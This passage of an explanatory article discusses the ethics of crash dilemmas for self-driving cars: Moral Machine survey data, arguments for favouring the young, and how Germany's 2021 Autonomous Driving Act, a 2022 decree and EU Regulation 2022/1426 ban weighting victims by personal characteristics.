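Someone who thinks a child's death is twice as bad should therefore put the child at risk, and someone who thinks it is ten times as bad should not. Both would have clicked on the same picture in the Moral Machine, so even a government that wanted to follow public opinion could not work out from these data how the software should behave.

### The case for asking the public anyway

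Grunwald's death-penalty comparison misses the Moral Machine researchers' position, because they never proposed to settle ethics by a vote. Jean-François Bonnefon, a senior member of the team, wrote that there is nothing wrong with trusting experts, but that the German commission should have let citizens state their preferences, especially where the experts disagreed. Edmond Awad repeated the team's concern about adoption in an interview that the World Economic Forum (2018) republished. In their 2020 reply, he and his colleagues added that although road deaths are inevitable, those that offend the public's moral sense and "derail the industry" can be avoided.

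This is a reason for a government to find out what people think before writing a rule, so that it can explain the rule more carefully if it is unpopular. It doesn't justify adopting a wrong rule because the public favours it.

Paulo and colleagues go further in a 2024 chapter that answers the philosopher John Harris, who had called the Moral Machine "useless" and insisted that preferences must respect the law. They reply that in a democracy a majority may change the law within constitutional limits. They consider it circular to dismiss a preference merely because it conflicts with existing law, since one could just as well demand that the law change. They also cite evidence that the order and wording of questions sway the moral judgments of professional philosophers as much as everyone else's. But in Germany the constitutional limit is itself at issue, because the commission derived its ban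 from the protection of human dignity.

Savulescu and colleagues propose a procedure that gives public opinion a role in policy without letting it decide. Policymakers would first discard answers that depend on wording or mood, check that the sample represents the population, and compare what people say with what they do. They would then test the remaining preferences against the main ethical theories. They would have strong grounds to act on a preference that several theories support, but none to act on one that every reasonable theory rejects, even if it is popular.

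They apply the test to three theories. Kantians, as they describe them, believe that everyone's dignity deserves equal respect and that some people's rights must not be traded for the good of others. Utilitarians believe we should produce the most well-being. Contractualists, in a simplified version of John Rawls's theory, consider what we would choose if we did not know which person in the dilemma we were going to be. All three groups reject gender as a criterion. Utilitarians and contractualists want to save the greater number. Utilitarians and probably contractualists support favouring the young, while Kantians oppose it.

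Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no ready method for settling such divided cases. They suggest that only large differences in age might count. In a study they cite, participants chose which of two infants with different life expectancies to save. Most saved the one who would live much longer, but they tended to toss a coin when one would live to 40 and the other to 41. By analogy, a car might save a 10-year-old over an 80-year-old but toss a coin between a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old.

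The preference for the young also does not clearly pass the screening stage, because the share of people who want to save the young ranges from 22 to 96 percent in the table above, depending on the other answers available. Savulescu and colleagues considered the Moral Machine data robust, partly because players who read written descriptions answered like those who saw only pictures. But given this range, policymakers would need better data to meet the procedure's own standard before they gave the preference much weight.

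### Years left and years lived

Two arguments for saving the child do not depend on polls. The first is that the child would lose more years of life. If everyone lives to 85, a 10-year-old who dies loses 75 years and an 80-year-old loses five. The second is that the 80-year-old has already had a full share of life, while the child has had hardly any.

The two arguments can conflict. If a car must hit either a healthy 60-year-old or a 30-year-old with a year to live, counting the years ahead favours the 60-year-old, while counting the years lived favours the 30-year-old. Counting the years ahead also puts sick people behind healthy ones and, because women live longer on average, men behind women of the same age. Few supporters of the method would welcome those results, and Rule 9 prohibits both distinctions, as well as distinctions by age. The Federal Constitutional Court had also refused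 to count remaining years in its judgment on hijacked aircraft.

The argument from a fair share of life avoids these problems because it ignores health, sex and prospects. It still ranks one person's claim to life above another's, which the Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving would not accept. But its supporters can use the equal-risk argument that the commission made for reducing the number of victims.

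On any given day, a rule that spares the young does not lower everyone's risk equally. Over a whole life it looks different, since everyone who grows old was once young. Suppose that life has two stages, and that in each stage a person has a 2 in 100,000 chance of facing a dilemma against someone from the other stage. Suppose also that dying young costs 60 years of life and dying old costs 10. (All of these numbers are invented.)

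| Software | Risk of death while young | Risk of death while old | Average loss per lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| tosses a coin | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | about 6 hours |
| spares the younger person | 0 | 2 in 100,000 | just under 2 hours |

The lifetime risk of dying in this way is practically the same under both programs, but the second moves it to old age, when less is at stake. A person at the start of life who cared only about themselves would choose the second program, and so would everyone else born into the same system. Each person compares only the stages of their own life, so nobody has to decide that a child is worth more than a pensioner.

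The argument that favouring the young evens out over a lifetime is the best reply to Rule 9's ban on age distinctions, but it doesn't work for the rule's other categories. Few people change gender, so a policy of saving women would not even out. This may partly explain why survey respondents treat age so differently from gender.

The argument still has weaknesses. The commission wrote about reducing risk, and sparing the young does not reduce the risk of death. It helps only if we count the years of life lost, although here each person counts only their own. The first generation is a more serious problem. Someone who is 75 when the software comes into use never had its protection as a child and now faces twice the risk. Programming that saves the greater number can benefit everyone from the first day, but this policy would take decades to become fair, and a car could not exempt today's pensioners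 without giving up the policy. People also differ in when they are exposed to traffic. Someone who grows up in a village without self-driving cars and retires to a city full of them would face the added risk in old age after getting little of the protection in youth.

Favouring the young would also be technically difficult. Hölzer wrote in December 2025 that current systems cannot reliably detect age, gender or status, and cannot always count the people in front of them. He added that sensors have more difficulty with smaller objects, including children. A car that never classifies anyone by age may therefore protect children worse than adults. Rule 9 applies only once an accident is unavoidable, so manufacturers may still correct this by training cars to recognise children better and to slow down earlier when they detect them. This protects children without choosing anyone else as the victim.

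## How the ban became law, 2020 to 2026

The 2017 rules were advice that no manufacturer had to follow. That changed with the Autonomous Driving Act of July 2021, the first comprehensive national law for driverless cars. It added sections 1d to 1l to Germany's Road Traffic Act (StVG) and allows Level 4 vehicles on public roads, but only in areas an authority has approved. The federal government gave its reasons in the memorandum to its bill (Bundesregierung, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, 2021). Parliament passed the bill on 20 May (Bundestag, *Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, 2021).

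### From the commission's rules to section 1e

Section 1e(2) no. 2 requires every such vehicle to have an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions. In the table, a "legal interest" is anything the law protects, such as life, health or property.

| Requirement in section 1e(2) no. 2 | Commission's rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| (a) The system must aim to avoid and reduce harm | Rule 2: reduce harm until none is left | adopted |
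| (b) If harm to one legal interest or another is unavoidable, the system must consider their importance, with human life first | Rule 7: human life before animals and property | adopted |
| (c) If danger to one human life or another is unavoidable, the system must not add any weighting by personal characteristics | Rule 9, first sentence: no distinction by personal features | adopted |
| none | Rule 9, second sentence: no offsetting | left out |
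| none | Rule 9, third sentence: general programming to reduce injuries may be justifiable | left out |
| none | Rule 9, last sentence: no sacrifice of non-involved parties | left out, but a decree of 2022 has a related rule |

The government's memorandum gives the features named in Rule 9 as examples for clause (c), which lists none itself.

The ban's scope also changed slightly. Rule 9 covers every unavoidable accident, while clause (c) covers only those that endanger lives. Read literally, the clause would not stop a car from using age to decide who suffers a lesser injury, such as a broken leg. But the German word it uses is *Gefährdung*, "endangerment", so the ban applies even when no death is certain. This makes it better suited to real accidents than to the Moral Machine's scenarios, in which deaths are certain.

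The government's reasons were mostly constitutional. It wrote that any rule on dilemma situations must respect human dignity and the right to life and physical integrity, which Articles 1 and 2 of the Basic Law protect. It decided against regulating particular dilemmas because any list of cases would have gaps, and preferred an abstract rule that sets limits for programmers. The commission had reached a similar view in Rule 8.

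Under the Act, each vehicle also has a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch it off or approve manoeuvres remotely but does not have to watch it all the time. If the supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger other people, the vehicle must not carry it out and must bring itself to a safe state. The German federal government linked this duty to the accident rules in no. 2. The vehicle must handle sudden hazards without the supervisor, so its programming determines what it does in a real dilemma.

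The ban does not cover Level 3 cars, in which the system drives in some situations and the driver must take over on request. *Autonomes Fahren* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026), an overview by the German parliament's research service, lists the separate requirements for these cars in section 1a, and none of them concerns dilemma situations.

### Numbers of people and the car's own passengers

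If a driverless shuttle is about to hit three people but could swerve and hit one other person instead, clause (a) seems to favour swerving, since one death is less harm than three. Clause (b) doesn't help, because everyone at risk is human. Clause (c) doesn't apply either, because the size of a group is not a feature of anyone in it. On the wording alone, a manufacturer could program the shuttle either to swerve or to stay in its lane.

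Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, may still rule out swerving. A statute cannot permit what the Basic Law forbids, and the Federal Constitutional Court's judgment on hijacked aircraft applies whether or not the Act repeats it. The government also wrote that anyone weighing legal interests must consider the points the commission had raised. A court could use that remark to read the ban on offsetting into the Act, or it could equally conclude that parliament knew Rule 9 and chose to enact only part of it.

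The government's decree of 24 June 2022, which contains the detailed approval requirements, also covers cases where a car can protect its occupants only by endangering the lives of people outside. In such cases, the car must not rank the protection of the people outside below that of its occupants. Kirchmair calls this the "Mercedes rule" because it responded to a Mercedes representative who had said the company's cars would put their occupants first.

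Rule 9 bans sacrificing non-involved parties, but the decree requires only that people outside the car rank no lower than its occupants. A car that chose at random whether to save its passenger or a pedestrian would apparently comply with the decree, but it would break Rule 9 whenever it sacrificed the pedestrian. The decree also covers more people, since it protects other drivers as well as bystanders. It has no matching rule against ranking occupants below outsiders, although the commission had insisted that nobody may oblige a car's user to die for others.

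### What critics found missing

In *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* (2022), Kriebitz, Max and Lütge described the Act as a proof of concept for companies and public transport, and said parliament would have to revise it before private owners could use autonomous cars. Lütge had sat on the commission. They found the Act less detailed on unavoidable accidents than the commission's rules and objected that it does not define personal characteristics. They asked, for example, whether a car may hit a jaywalker rather than someone obeying the law.

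The government's examples of age, gender and constitution suggest, though not firmly, that the ban doesn't cover crossing on red, because they are all traits a person carries from one situation to the next. The court's judgment also shows that conduct can matter, since it treated hijackers differently from their passengers. But hijackers intend to kill and can stop at any time. A child who runs after a ball has broken a traffic rule too, and it would be strange if a law that forbids weighing the child's age allowed a car to count the running against the child.

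Given the views of the commission and the court, Kriebitz and colleagues thought it plausible that the Act follows a Kantian line and rejects weighing lives against each other by number. They still wanted parliament to state this clearly, because developers need an answer and it should not come from companies.

Kirchmair agrees that companies should not decide, but he argues that the Act is a poor model for other countries because it has no rule on the number of lives at stake. He attributes Germany's reluctance to weigh lives to its history, its Kantian tradition and its constitution's explicit protection of dignity, which Austria's constitution, for example, lacks. Elsewhere in Europe, the main standard would be Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which also obliges states to take measures to protect life. He argues that if the law forbids cars to save the larger group,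 the state lets people die whom it could have saved, and must justify that too.

Kirchmair admits that the Convention does not settle the matter. Its text permits lethal force only for a few purposes, such as defending someone against unlawful violence, and steering a car towards the smaller group is not among them. He relies partly on the *Finogenov* case, about the gas that Russian forces used to end the siege of a Moscow theatre. The European Court of Human Rights accepted the use of this potentially lethal gas because the hostages had a real chance of survival. But Kirchmair concedes that the case differs because the gas was also meant to save the hostages themselves. A pedestrian hit by a car steering away from three strangers gains nothing from the manoeuvre, unless one returns to the commission's argument that everyone's risk was lower beforehand.

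Kirchmair also cites the Moral Machine as evidence that the public wants cars to save more lives. He thinks surveys can't settle the question alone, but that a strong tendency in them shouldn't be ignored. However, the experiment found an equally strong preference for saving the young, which the Act overrides. Public support can therefore justify a rule favouring the larger group only if there is also a reason to treat numbers differently from age. The later surveys provide part of that reason, because support for saving the larger group held up better than support for saving the young. Kirchmair's main reason for the rule is the state's duty to protect life, which would still apply if the surveys had found the opposite.

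### What the ban asks of software

Clause (c) is harder to obey than it looks. A programmer can leave age out, but clause (a) also requires reducing harm, and age affects how badly people are hurt.

A planner is the part of the software that chooses the car's path. One common way to build it is to estimate, for each possible path, how likely the car is to hit each person and how serious the injury would be. The planner multiplies the two figures, adds up the results and takes the path with the lowest total. Suppose the car can no longer stop and must pass close to either a 25-year-old or an 80-year-old. On either path, it has a 10 percent chance of hitting the person. A collision would kill the younger person in 10 percent of cases and the older one, whose body is more fragile, in 30 percent. (These numbers are invented.) The expected deaths are

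towards the younger person: 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01

towards the older person: 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03

The planner will steer towards the younger person every time, even though nobody has programmed it to value older people more. The outcome still depends on age, and it is the opposite of what Moral Machine participants preferred.

To comply with clause (c), the programmer could use the same figure for everyone, say 20 percent. Both paths then score 0.02, and the car needs an impartial way to break the tie. If it chooses at random, the true average is also 0.02 deaths, against 0.01 for the planner that used age. In this example, the ban results in one additional death in every hundred such situations. The Act does not rank clause (a) against clause (c), but a specific prohibition normally limits a general aim, and the government expressly named physical constitution as a forbidden ground.

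Deleting the age variable may not be enough, because a system that learns from accident data could pick up the same pattern from a person's height, posture, walking speed or walking frame. The planner also needs some of this information, such as walking speed, to predict where a pedestrian will be in two seconds. The Act prohibits weighting people by personal characteristics but does not prohibit detecting those characteristics. The sensible rule is probably that the car may use how a person moves to estimate whether it will hit them, but may not use who they are to estimate how much the collision would matter.

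German law gives manufacturers a reason to detect age. Section 3(2a) of the road traffic regulations (StVO) requires drivers to take special care around children, older people and people who need help, in particular by slowing down and being ready to brake. Under section 1e of the Road Traffic Act (StVG), an autonomous vehicle must obey the traffic rules addressed to drivers. It must therefore either treat every pedestrian this carefully or recognise older people in ordinary traffic and then disregard their age once an accident is unavoidable.

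It is hard to say when that moment comes. Kriebitz and colleagues cite research by Geisslinger and colleagues on trajectory planning, the continuous calculation of a car's path, to argue that risk is present long before any crash. A car that moves away from a cyclist may come closer to a truck, and its programming fixes that trade-off in advance. If clause (c) applied to every small shift of risk, it would apply to almost all driving. The government described the clause as a rule for dilemmas, which supports the narrower reading, but a planner that uses one formula for all situations has no separate dilemma mode for the ban to apply to. The safest design would never use personal features to estimate injury, only to make the car more careful.

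The manufacturer must declare to the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt (KBA), the Federal Motor Transport Authority, that the vehicle meets the requirements of section 1e. The federal government wrote that, for a transitional period, this declaration would be enough where the authority could not yet test a requirement. The bill also requires the vehicle's keeper to store data after accidents, near misses and unplanned swerves. These data include position, speed, acceleration and software version, but not how the system classified the people around it. An investigator with only these data could establish that the car swerved, but would struggle to establish whether people's ages influenced the swerve.

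### The ban in European law and the work of the UN

In September 2020 a European Commission expert group published a report on the ethics of connected and automated vehicles. The group's chair, Jean-François Bonnefon of the Moral Machine team, had criticised the German commission for not asking citizens. According to Kirchmair, the group doubted that a car could easily switch from general risk reduction to a special program for dilemmas. It did not offer a concrete solution for every dilemma, and it recommended involving the public.

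On 5 August 2022 the European Commission adopted a ban much like Germany's in Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, which sets the technical requirements for approving fully automated vehicles. When a risk to one human life or another is unavoidable, the system "shall not provide for any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics". Under the next sentence, the protection of people outside the vehicle must not be "subordinated" to that of people inside, which corresponds to the German decree of six weeks earlier. Like the German Act, the regulation has no explicit rule on the number of people at risk. It requires the system to minimise risks to occupants and other road users, and Kirchmair notes that this could be read as allowing or forbidding a car to steer towards a smaller group.

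The regulation also includes a provision, absent from the German Act, that the car's strategy for avoiding or softening a collision should take account of the "vulnerability of road users involved". This probably refers to people without a vehicle around them, such as pedestrians and cyclists, because including the frailty of old age would contradict the ban a few lines above. The regulation also implements an earlier one on vehicle safety, whose German title refers to "unprotected" road users. On this reading, a car may take into account that a cyclist is easier to injure than a driver, but not that an old cyclist is easier to injure than a young one.

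An approval under these rules is valid throughout the EU, including in France, which is part of the Southern cluster, where respondents strongly preferred to spare the young. But the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages reported in May 2026 that manufacturers could obtain EU approval for Level 4 vehicles only in small series, up to 1,500 a year. In the United States, Kirchmair, writing in 2023, found no federal or state rule on dilemma situations.

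The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, which prepares international vehicle regulations, has approached safety in terms of overall risk. Kriebitz and colleagues quote its principle that an automated vehicle must not cause "any non-tolerable risk". A UN regulation on automated driving systems was still to come when Bitkom, the German digital industry association, published *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* in February 2026. Bitkom expected the regulation to require the absence of unreasonable risk and wanted Germany to adopt the same wording. Such a standard limits how much danger remains after all precautions, but does not determine who bears it. A car could meet the standard and still favour the young, so the standard could supplement a ban on weighting by personal features but not replace one.

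### The evaluation and the law in 2026

The Act requires the transport ministry to evaluate it after the end of 2023 and report to parliament, and to do so again by 2030 if necessary. The bill listed three main subjects for the evaluation, which did not include dilemma situations: the effect on the development of autonomous driving, data protection, and lessons from test permits. The government confirmed in a written answer to members of the Bundestag that the evaluation would take place, but its outcome is unclear. In the research service's overview of May 2026, the chapter on studies of the law's weaknesses has sections on reports from innocam.NRW, Fraunhofer IAO and TÜV, but none on an evaluation by the ministry.

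The ban was still in force when the research service finished that overview on 28 May 2026. By then parliament had another bill to amend the Road Traffic Act. The KBA (2026) commented on its provisions about digital documents, vehicle data, automated driving and the trade in penalty points. According to the research service, the part on automated driving mainly replaces the term "highly or fully automated", which the Act uses for Level 3 cars, with "automated". Amendments took effect on 1 July, and AUTO BILD's *Punktehandel wird ab 1. Juli hart bestraft!* lists points trading, driving licences, fines and camera cars among their subjects. None of these descriptions mentions a change to the dilemma rule in section 1e.

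Industry has not asked for one either. Bitkom proposed dozens of changes to the Act, the decree and related laws, from faster approvals to letting a company serve as technical supervisor, but left clauses (a) to (c) alone. One of its proposals would have driverless cars make a short recording whenever an accident happens, since there may be no human witness on board. This could make the ban easier to enforce, but it would help with clause (c) only if the recording included what the software had inferred about the people in front of the car.

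The research service found that manufacturers had not introduced Level 4 vehicles in Germany on any significant scale, though many cities were testing them in public transport and some German manufacturers planned to launch robotaxis during 2026.
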